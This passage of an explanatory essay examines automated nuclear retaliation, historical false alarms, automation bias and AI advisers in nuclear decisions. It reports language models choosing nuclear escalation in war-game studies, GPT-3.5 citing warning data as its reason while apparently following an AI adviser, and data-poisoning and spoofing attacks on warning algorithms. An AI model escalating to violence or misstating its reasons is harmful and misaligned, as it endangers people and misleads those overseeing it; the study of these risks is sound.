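A leader who expects an enemy to target him personally has the strongest reason to overcome this reluctance. South Korea's war plans include precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leaders. 38 North interpreted the automatic rule in 2022 as a sign of Kim's growing fear of such strikes, and the Institute for the Study of War suggests the same fear may explain the new clause on delegation.

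Fear of decapitation has so far led governments to arrange retaliation in advance, but as far as outsiders know, none has removed people from the launch. Kim appears to rely on prepared orders and a command organisation of his own appointees. Like the Soviet bunker, Eisenhower's predelegation and the British letters, this leaves some risk that the people left behind will disobey.

Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to automate retaliation to grow if conventional war becomes so fast that a government fears losing its command posts within hours. They recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, so that leaders have less reason to automate in self-defence. Missile submarines already provide much of this second-strike strength for the United States and Russia. North Korea has a smaller arsenal and no known missile-warning satellites, so its leader has more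 to fear from a surprise attack. But an automatic trigger there would also receive less information, and might have to treat a lost connection to Kim as proof that he was dead.

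## How an automatic trigger could fire on a false alarm

Missile-warning systems routinely raise false alarms, and duty officers dismiss nearly all of them within minutes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts 3,850 conference calls between American command posts in the eighteen months to June 1980. Most concerned harmless signals or changes to the sensors, but in 147 the officers had to assess a possible threat to North America. Four alarms led to a second call with more senior people, and none led to the final call, which includes the president.

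Two of those four alarms came from computer faults. In another, a radar in Oregon reported a launch after picking up an old rocket falling out of orbit. The fourth involved real missiles. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 as part of their training, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The call ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

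People could look for more evidence before they acted. An automatic trigger would apply its rule to whatever data it received, so whether it would have fired in the best-known alarms depends on how its designers wrote the rule and where they connected it.

### A simulated attack and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

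*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes NORAD's false alarm of November 9, 1979, to a training tape that someone had loaded into the wrong computer. The cause is less clear in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), which reports that test software simulating an attack had somehow reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

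Officials discovered the mistake when they checked the raw satellite data behind the display and found no launches. Radar sites reported none either, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

A trigger connected to the display would have fired. The simulation included all the signals of a Soviet first strike, so it could have satisfied even a rule requiring both satellite and radar evidence, if the trigger received both from the same central computer.

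The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles on their way and, eighteen seconds later, many more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

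Hart and Goldwater found that every command post disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. A failing 46-cent computer chip had produced the false data. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent out a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

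On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. SAC again sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

SAC's response is the best historical evidence of what happens when people follow a fixed rule during a false alarm. Its duty officers had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, and they did so twice in four days, the second time while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. The alerts did little harm because the crews could switch their engines off again. An automatic trigger that launched missiles under the same rule would have started a nuclear war on 3 June. SAC later told its officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors.

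In his memoirs, the former defense secretary Robert Gates recounted a false warning that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had described to him. By this account, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back with 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Only the figure of 2,200 fits the chip's error. On either date, Brzezinski's own judgement was not enough to reject the warning, and he changed his mind because of independent sensor data.

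Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, said that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators' view is better supported, because no alarm reached the stage at which the president joins the call. But they were confident because trained people evaluated the data at every step, and a fully automatic trigger would remove those people.

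### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would lose most of its strength on its long path through the atmosphere. That night, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lined up. High clouds, which were above much of the air that would normally absorb the light, probably reflected it straight into the infrared sensor.

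Petrov decided the alarm was false mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. His first reason came from his understanding of nuclear strategy, not from the satellite data.

A programmer could turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule. For example, a trigger that ignored any attack of fewer than 50 missiles would not have fired on the false alarm that sunlight caused in 1983. But a few missiles are enough to kill a country's leaders, so the same rule would ignore the decapitation attack that the trigger is supposed to answer. Lowering the threshold to catch a small attack would make the trigger vulnerable to similar false alarms.

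*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, probably overstates the danger when it says that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov did not control any missiles, and more senior commanders would have had to assess the warning. If Podvig's account of Soviet procedure is right, even a warning that the leaders believed would have led only to the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for nuclear explosions. A trigger that acted on satellite data alone would have skipped all of these steps, so the clouds could have set off a launch.

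### A research rocket that looked like a Trident

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. They had fired many rockets from the same site, but this one was configured differently.

Forden and colleagues show how closely the rocket resembled an American Trident missile. Its first two stages separated below the radar's view. The burnt-out third stage then trailed the fourth at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's spent first stage trails the missile, while the fourth stage climbed like a Trident's second stage. The rocket also dropped its nosecone at a similar height and speed. A Russian computer compared the track with its database and classified the rocket as a Trident, according to the Union of Concerned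 Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*.

The rocket's path made the error more alarming because it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

Russian commanders had evidence that the alarm was false. Their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, and the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had also told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. An automatic system would also have lacked that notice unless someone had entered it.

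A trigger that waited for a large attack would not have fired. But the Russians feared an explosion that would blind their radars, and a blinded trigger would have no data when the main attack arrived. A planner might therefore reasonably want a rule to launch before the radars were lost, and under that rule one research rocket could have set off the trigger.

Western writers have often treated this as the closest call of the nuclear age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment" of that age. President Yeltsin said the day after the launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In 2000 Forden and two colleagues wrote that Yeltsin had been directly involved in the decision not to retaliate. But one of those colleagues, Podvig, told Russia Matters in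 2020 that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rated the danger at three out of ten. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed what happened.

### What a second kind of sensor catches

Dual phenomenology works because two physically different kinds of sensor tend to produce different errors. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket's flame to an infrared satellite but produces no radar echo, while space debris produces an echo but no flame. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. The United States had no warning satellites in service to check the report against.

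The table applies three simple trigger rules to the alarms. The first uses data from the central warning display, the second reads one kind of sensor directly, and the third requires direct evidence from both satellites and radar.

| Alarm | Central display | One kind of sensor | Satellites and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, simulated attack | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Fires if 200 missiles are enough | Does not fire | Does not fire |
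| September 1983, sunlight | Fires if five missiles are enough | Satellite version fires if five are enough | Does not fire |
| January 1995, research rocket | Fires if one missile is enough | Radar version fires if one is enough | Does not fire |
| March 1980, Soviet training launch | Fires if a possible impact in America is enough | Fires on the same condition | Fires on the same condition |

Requiring direct evidence from both kinds of sensor would have prevented a launch in all four of the famous cases. It might not have done so in March 1980, because the missiles were real. Two sensors could have confirmed that the missiles were in flight, but officers still had to wait until the missiles' paths showed where they would land.

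The two-sensor rule also takes time and needs good coverage. Radar may detect a low-flying weapon only two minutes before impact, so a designer who wants to meet that deadline will be tempted to drop the second check. Coverage was a serious problem for Russia after the Cold War. Forden and colleagues cite an American estimate from around 2000 that Russian satellites could watch the American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. During the gaps, a two-sensor trigger would either not work or have to accept radar alone.

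Because submarine missiles can wait, an automatic trigger for them could be made safer by requiring nuclear explosions on the country's territory, as Perimeter does. None of the five alarms in the table would have set off such a trigger, because a false warning of approaching missiles would not be enough. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could still set it off wrongly.

### How often an alarm would be real

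Even a very good warning system can produce more false alarms than real ones if attacks are rare enough. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and a false alarm passes every check once a century. In an average year, the system would produce 0.00099 real alarms (0.001 × 0.99) and 0.01 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01), or about 9 per cent. A trigger that fired on every such alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. If it stayed on for 50 years, it would have a 39 per cent chance of firing by mistake.

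To make 99 per cent of alarms real, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about one every 100,000 years. Even if the system detected every real attack, the 9 per cent share of alarms that are real would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Nobody could demonstrate such reliability from experience. The United States has had missile-warning radars since about 1960, and no known false alarm has led to a launch. By a standard statistical rule, 66 years without such a launch show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 22 years. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 years would take about 300,000 years without a mistake. People also stopped the false alarms in this record, so it is even weaker evidence about a system without them.

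Supporters of an automatic trigger can reply that it would be switched on only in a crisis, when an attack is much more likely. That higher likelihood changes the result a great deal.

| Chance of a real attack | False alarms that pass every check | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | One per century | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | One per 100,000 years | 99% |
| 1 in 10 during a month-long crisis | One per century | 99% |
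| 1 in 10 during a month-long crisis | One per year | 54% |

The third row assumes that the warning system works as well in a crisis as in peacetime, which is probably untrue. Armies would be moving missiles and launching some of them, and both sides might be jamming radars or attacking satellites. If these conditions made false alarms a hundred times as frequent, an alarm would be only slightly more likely to be real than false. The higher figure also would not apply if a leader switched the trigger on after mistakenly concluding that an attack was likely.

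### When several algorithms agree

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard against errors is a rule that several different algorithms must agree. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason's work on human error. Each slice has holes, but in different places, so another slice should stop a mistake that gets through the first. They also point out that about three dozen American accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950 caused no nuclear explosion, which they attribute to redundant safety features.

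If three algorithms failed independently and each mistook one harmless event in 100 for an attack, all three would make the same mistake only once in a million events (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each algorithm's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a faulty sensor. One event in 1,000 then produces a shared error (0.1 × 0.01), while the other errors coincide less than once in a million events. The combined system therefore fails about a thousand times as often as in the first calculation. With a fourth algorithm, independent errors would coincide even less often, but shared errors would still occur once in 1,000 events.

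In 1979 and 1980, American officers had to judge about 98 possible threats a year. An automatic system facing that many would make a mistake about once in 10,000 years if it misjudged one threat in a million, and about once a decade if it misjudged one in 1,000. These error rates are invented, and a modern warning system would face a different number of events, but the gap between the two results would remain.

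The false alarm of November 1979 shows how a single cause could mislead several algorithms at once. Three excellent algorithms reading NORAD's live data could all have correctly recognised the pattern of a massive Soviet attack, because the software behind the alarm had been written to imitate one. To make the algorithms more independent, designers would have to give them different sensors, communication lines and computers, as well as different code. Different training data would help too, although all of it might come from the same simulations.

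Requiring agreement also makes the system miss more real attacks. If three independent algorithms each recognise 90 per cent of them, all three will recognise only 73 per cent. Lowther and McGiffin would send disagreements to a human, which is the right choice for safety. But more than a quarter of real attacks would then depend on the human response that the automatic mode is meant to replace.

### Learning without examples

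Machine learning makes it harder to estimate these error rates, because there are no real nuclear missile attacks for a program to learn from. Horowitz told Field in 2019 that developers would therefore have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated data.

Hruby and Miller (2021) point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that developers have test data on what a missile launch looks like, and can fill gaps by modelling how a rocket burns its fuel. Developers have much less data on failures of the warning system. So software may become very good at recognising a rocket while its ability to tell an attack from a test, an accident or a malfunction remains uncertain.

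A simulation also includes only what its designers thought of. They can add clouds that reflect sunlight because that has happened, but not the next unexpected combination of a satellite's position, the weather and a software fault. Hruby and Miller call the result "brittle failure", in which a system works well on familiar cases but fails completely on one outside its training. Rule-based software has the same weakness in cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but an engineer can at least inspect the rules.

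New weapons add to the difficulty because a program that has to sort every object into a type it knows may misclassify an unfamiliar missile, much as the Russian computer did with the Black Brant. Designers can add an "unknown" category, but they must then decide how the trigger should respond to it. Ignoring unknown objects would give an enemy a reason to build a new kind of weapon, while treating them as attacks would mean that any new type of research rocket could set off the trigger.

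An enemy may also try to cause errors. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts misleading examples into the program's training data. In spoofing, the attacker alters the trained program's inputs, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Hruby and Miller warn that poisoning is often hard to detect until the program makes a mistake. A hacker could also break into the network and send the same false sensor readings to every algorithm that uses them.

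A nuclear-armed enemy would have little reason to provoke a launch against itself. It would more likely want to hide an attack, or to raise so many false alarms that the other side stopped trusting its warnings. A third country or a terrorist group might have more reason to fake an attack. Hart and Goldwater worried about deception in 1980, asking whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray, erroneous data.

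General-purpose AI has improved greatly since these warnings. A current model could easily produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, so it might avoid some mistakes that a simple classifier would make. But developers still couldn't measure how often its judgement was right, because they would have no real attacks to test it on.

### Two triggers facing each other

A false alarm can cause real military activity that the other side may detect. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

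There is no evidence that this happened in 1979 or 1980. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he did so days later, after American newspapers had reported the incident. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert at the time.

With two automated systems, the reaction could be much faster. Suppose an American computer wrongly detects an attack and orders bombers into the air and submarines out of port. Russian software detects these movements, classifies them as preparation for a strike and lowers the amount of evidence it needs before it reports an attack. Russian forces disperse in response, and the American system counts this as further evidence of the attack it wrongly detected.

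Such an exchange dies out if each response is smaller than the step that prompted it. If the first step has size 1 and every response is *k* times as large as the step before, the total activity is 1 + *k* + *k*² + ..., which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is twice the first step when *k* is 0.5 and ten times the first step when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or above, the total keeps growing. This model is simplified, but it explains why delay and doubt can be useful. An officer who waits for more information before responding makes *k* smaller, while software designed to match every move at once could push it above 1.

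Two automatic triggers would also double the number of ways a war could start by mistake. If one fired on a false alarm, the other would detect real missiles and respond as designed. If each side's system fired on a false alarm once a century, an accidental war would be likely about once every 50 years. Even if one country perfected its own system, the other's errors could still start a war.

### How AI could reduce false alarms

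Better sensors and software can make false alarms rarer, which is a strong argument for using AI in warning systems. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the most important service of the American warning satellites had been to show leaders that nobody had launched a missile. After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union apparently used a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not affect both views at once. NORAD built a separate centre for testing software, changed the format of its line-checking messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. GAO testified that fixing the faulty chip and the test procedures had cost over $16 million by 1985.

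AI might have identified some past false alarms sooner. A program that looks for faulty equipment, one of the uses Agahi describes, would probably have noticed that the command posts were receiving different numbers in June 1980. Another could have calculated that the sun was in line with the satellite and the missile field in 1983. In 1995, software with access to Norway's notice might have connected it with the rocket. The simulated attack of 1979 would have been harder to catch from the display alone, because it was meant to look real. The remedy was to keep test software away from the live system, which does not require AI.

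Researchers broadly agree on which uses of AI are safer. Hruby and Miller concluded in 2021 that using AI for more reliable communications and decision support was relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but that automated retaliation was "highly risky" and governments should avoid it. In 2026 Agahi also saw benefits for warning and verification, but cautioned that software may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

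The Texas National Security Review article argues that the risk may change over time. When a technology is new, people may expect too much of it and overlook its errors, a tendency known as automation bias. Later, they may trust it too little. The risk is lowest when their trust matches the technology's performance. The article also argues that the danger may be exaggerated, because armed forces test their systems strictly, want them to work and have leaders who dislike giving up control. It predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their forces would survive a first strike.

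Even a large improvement in warning would leave an automatic trigger unsafe. In the peacetime example, suppose AI removed nine out of ten of the false alarms that pass every check, leaving one every 1,000 years. The chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 to about 50 per cent. That would greatly help officers who can check other sensors and wait, but a trigger that fired on every alarm would still be wrong about half the time.

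## Whether a person in the loop gives real control

In the best-known false alarms, people prevented a launch by looking for evidence beyond the warning in front of them. Governments that keep a human in the loop want to preserve that check. But a president with two minutes, one screen and a recommendation to launch could satisfy a requirement for human approval by simply agreeing, without looking for any other evidence.

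### Why people want a human to decide

The most practical argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people understand context. Shanahan lists causal reasoning, common sense, emotional awareness and moral judgement among the abilities that he thinks machines cannot replicate. Petrov, for example, doubted his warning because he thought a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. Part of Shanahan's list is out of date, since current AI models reason well about causes and context. People are still better at finding evidence that no designer planned for. An official can telephone an ally, ask a radar crew what they see, or notice that the supposed attacker's foreign minister is in the next room.

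The argument from moral responsibility holds that, however capable the machine is, a decision to kill millions of people needs someone who understands what it means and accepts it as their own. Accountability means that others can demand an explanation and punish a bad decision. A nuclear war might leave no court or electorate to do this, so accountability has to work mainly beforehand, through the threat of blame, which makes officials careful but has no such effect on software.

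People are also reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne suggests that the taboo against using them may rest partly on fear and on emotional reactions to images of Hiroshima, which a machine would not feel. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which one player, acting as head of government, reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the arsenal. An enemy may count on this reluctance, which weakens deterrence, although even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack.

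Finally, people can doubt an order. Advisers, command-centre staff or crews might stop if something looked wrong. But a submarine's crew sees only the order and its codes, so most of the useful doubt has to come from the few people who see the warning data.

People are not reliable either. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation for a missile attack that was not happening. A human decision adds safety only if the person has something the machine lacks, such as other evidence, another way of reasoning or a reluctance to kill.

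### Approving without deciding

Researchers have documented automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, in aviation, healthcare and military command. Launch on warning leaves a president minutes at best, which may be too little time to do more than accept or reject the assessment on the screen.

An undergraduate thesis tested this with nuclear decisions. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey experiment with 113 people. Each participant worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, some more alarming than others. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

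One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that Tao had manipulated but that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments proved accurate all four times for one of the AI groups, but for the other, the AI gave an absurdly high risk in one calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI reported a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

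In that last crisis, 31.4 per cent of people with the apparently reliable AI launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, so the threefold increase depends on about eight extra people. More than two thirds of those with the apparently reliable AI still rejected its advice.

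The AI's probability estimate may have influenced people as much as its recommendation. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent, and anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent was already above that threshold. Software that gives only a probability, without advice, could have a similar effect.

It was reasonable to give some weight to an adviser that had been right four times, but four successes are weak evidence for a decision of this kind. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time will get four in a row right about 41 per cent of the time.

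Tao also ran the same experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the apparently reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data as its reason and did not mention the AI's advice. These results are a problem for any plan to have one AI check another, and for a leader who hopes to test a recommendation by asking the software to explain it. Both models are now old, and ten runs per condition is a very small sample.

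The human results have several limits. About 68 per cent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the experiment measured the bias in only one crisis. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to confident advice from any source. Real leaders might take more care because the stakes are real. They might also defer more because they would be under stress, unable to check thousands of indicators, and used to a system that had always been right for years. The participants were also deciding whether to strike first, whereas a president warned of a Russian attack would be deciding whether to retaliate. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias can affect a nuclear decision, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a command post.

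### Teams that gave the decision away

Leaders may also take themselves out of the loop. In Schneider and colleagues' war game, 580 players formed 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

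The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them.

| Who had a cyber weapon | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
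| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Fear of losing command did not lead teams to strike first. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon of its own, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. But Schneider and colleagues also report that "many teams" responded by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or by automating it, though they give no percentage for either.

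The teams were vague about what they wanted to automate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another planned to protect its command system by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level". A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, "including submarines", had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The published extracts do not describe sensors, a test for false alarms or an off switch. "Dead hand orders" could be instructions to human officers, and an "autonomous" site could be one where the local commander decides. The game therefore shows that some players were willing to loosen central control, but it does not show how often they wanted a machine to launch.

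One team told lower commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. Under that rule, a hacker could start a nuclear war even if no one had fired a missile.

The players faced no live opponent and never saw the results of their arrangements. The researchers had also deliberately made the cyber threat unrealistically strong, to test whether even an extreme one would change behaviour. Still, players moved towards automation because they feared their orders would not get through. A six-minute deadline was not the reason, since both scenarios together took about three hours. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, which would address that fear while leaving the decision with people. Without such improvements, leaders who promise human control in peacetime may abandon it in a crisis.

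### Language models as national leaders

In February 2026, news reports claimed that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated wars. The figure comes from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

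On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, declared an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A model could win outright by gaining enough territory. Twelve of the games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won.

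Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see. A game counted towards the 95 per cent if at least one action had a value of 450 or more, the level of a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. That range also includes two options worded as threats, one of them against major cities and the other called a "final nuclear warning". Payne counts three cases in which a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be slightly below 95 per cent.

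The 95 per cent is 20 games out of 21. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, which has caused confusion. The university's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent for tactical use, which is probably a mix-up with the 76 per cent of games that reached strategic threats.

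| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical strike level or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Counting the games in which a choice occurs at least once makes an occasional choice look almost universal. The average game included about 31 choices of action. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the tactical level, 96 per cent of games would reach it at least once. According to a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 per cent of its actions. In Schneider's second scenario, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons, but each team made only one plan. Comparing 9 per cent of plans with 95 per cent of games would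 therefore be badly misleading. The two games are also too different to show whether people or models are more cautious.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a strategic threat had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Random accidents could make a nuclear-level action more severe, but never less. The LessWrong critique counts 46 such accidents. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both counted under GPT-5.2, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

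None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would also face a deadline, so an AI adviser that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might recommend an attack when time was running out.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use when they asked models for one-off recommendations. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 76 escalation scenarios, with no opponent and no score. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and a strike in at most 1.9 per cent. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent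 of the questions. A president would probably see one answer and could not know that a second run might have recommended something else.

Neither study tested a system that any government is known to use for nuclear launch. Payne gave general-purpose models full authority over imaginary countries, with no radar data to interpret and no staff or crew to object. Perimeter checks fixed conditions after an attack and does not bargain over territory. Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his short account of the work, that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but argues that the results matter because models are starting to advise human strategists. The games are evidence of what such models might recommend, or what they might do if a government delegated decisions to them. They included no human adviser or leader, so they cannot show whether a person would stop a bad recommendation.

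### Many small influences on one decision

Shanahan argues that a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not address most of AI's influence on nuclear decisions. Image-recognition software might flag unusual activity at a missile base, while a language model summarises intelligence reports and another tool helps officers plan for a conventional war. Even if these tools are outside the nuclear command system, each can contribute to assessments that reach the president, who may not know that AI was involved.

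Errors can spread through such a chain and look like agreement between separate reports. Suppose a president initially sees a 1 per cent chance that an attack is coming, then receives three reports, each ten times as likely if the attack is real. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If all three repeat one mistaken image analysis, they count as a single report and the chance should be about 9 per cent, though the briefing might look the same.

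Human analysts also repeat each other's mistakes, and Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those before AI. He describes a plausible mechanism but gives no case in which it has affected a nuclear decision. He also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's statement a year earlier that the updated American systems would include AI. But AI could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly without a state deciding to put it into those systems, because each office can adopt a useful tool for its own reasons without anyone considering the combined effect.

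Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants governments to study these connections now, because a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. A disclosure label would do little good if it appeared on every page of a briefing. Listing the separate observations behind each conclusion would be more useful, because a leader could then see when three reports came from one photograph.

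### What would make the control real

The person in the loop needs enough time to do something other than agree. A government can provide that time for submarine missiles by refusing to launch them on warning alone, which extends the time for a decision from minutes to hours. For silo missiles under a launch-on-warning plan, no improvement to the display would give the person enough time for a serious inquiry.

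The person also needs information that has not passed through the same software, such as a direct report from a radar crew, unprocessed satellite data or confirmation of a nuclear explosion. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit trust in data. A leader with only one source could not detect such an attack. Tao also recommends preventing different AI systems from having access to each other's results. Officers could also give their own estimate before they see the machine's, so that it does not influence them.

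Approval means little unless the person can refuse. Officers must also be able to report doubts without fear of punishment. In the United States, an adviser who doubts the warning cannot stop a president who accepts it. Letting a second official demand a short delay when sensors disagree would help, and for submarines the delay would do almost no harm. The LessWrong critique suggests using AI as a third party that could veto an escalation but never start one. An enemy might try to hack such a veto to prevent retaliation, so people would need a way to override it.

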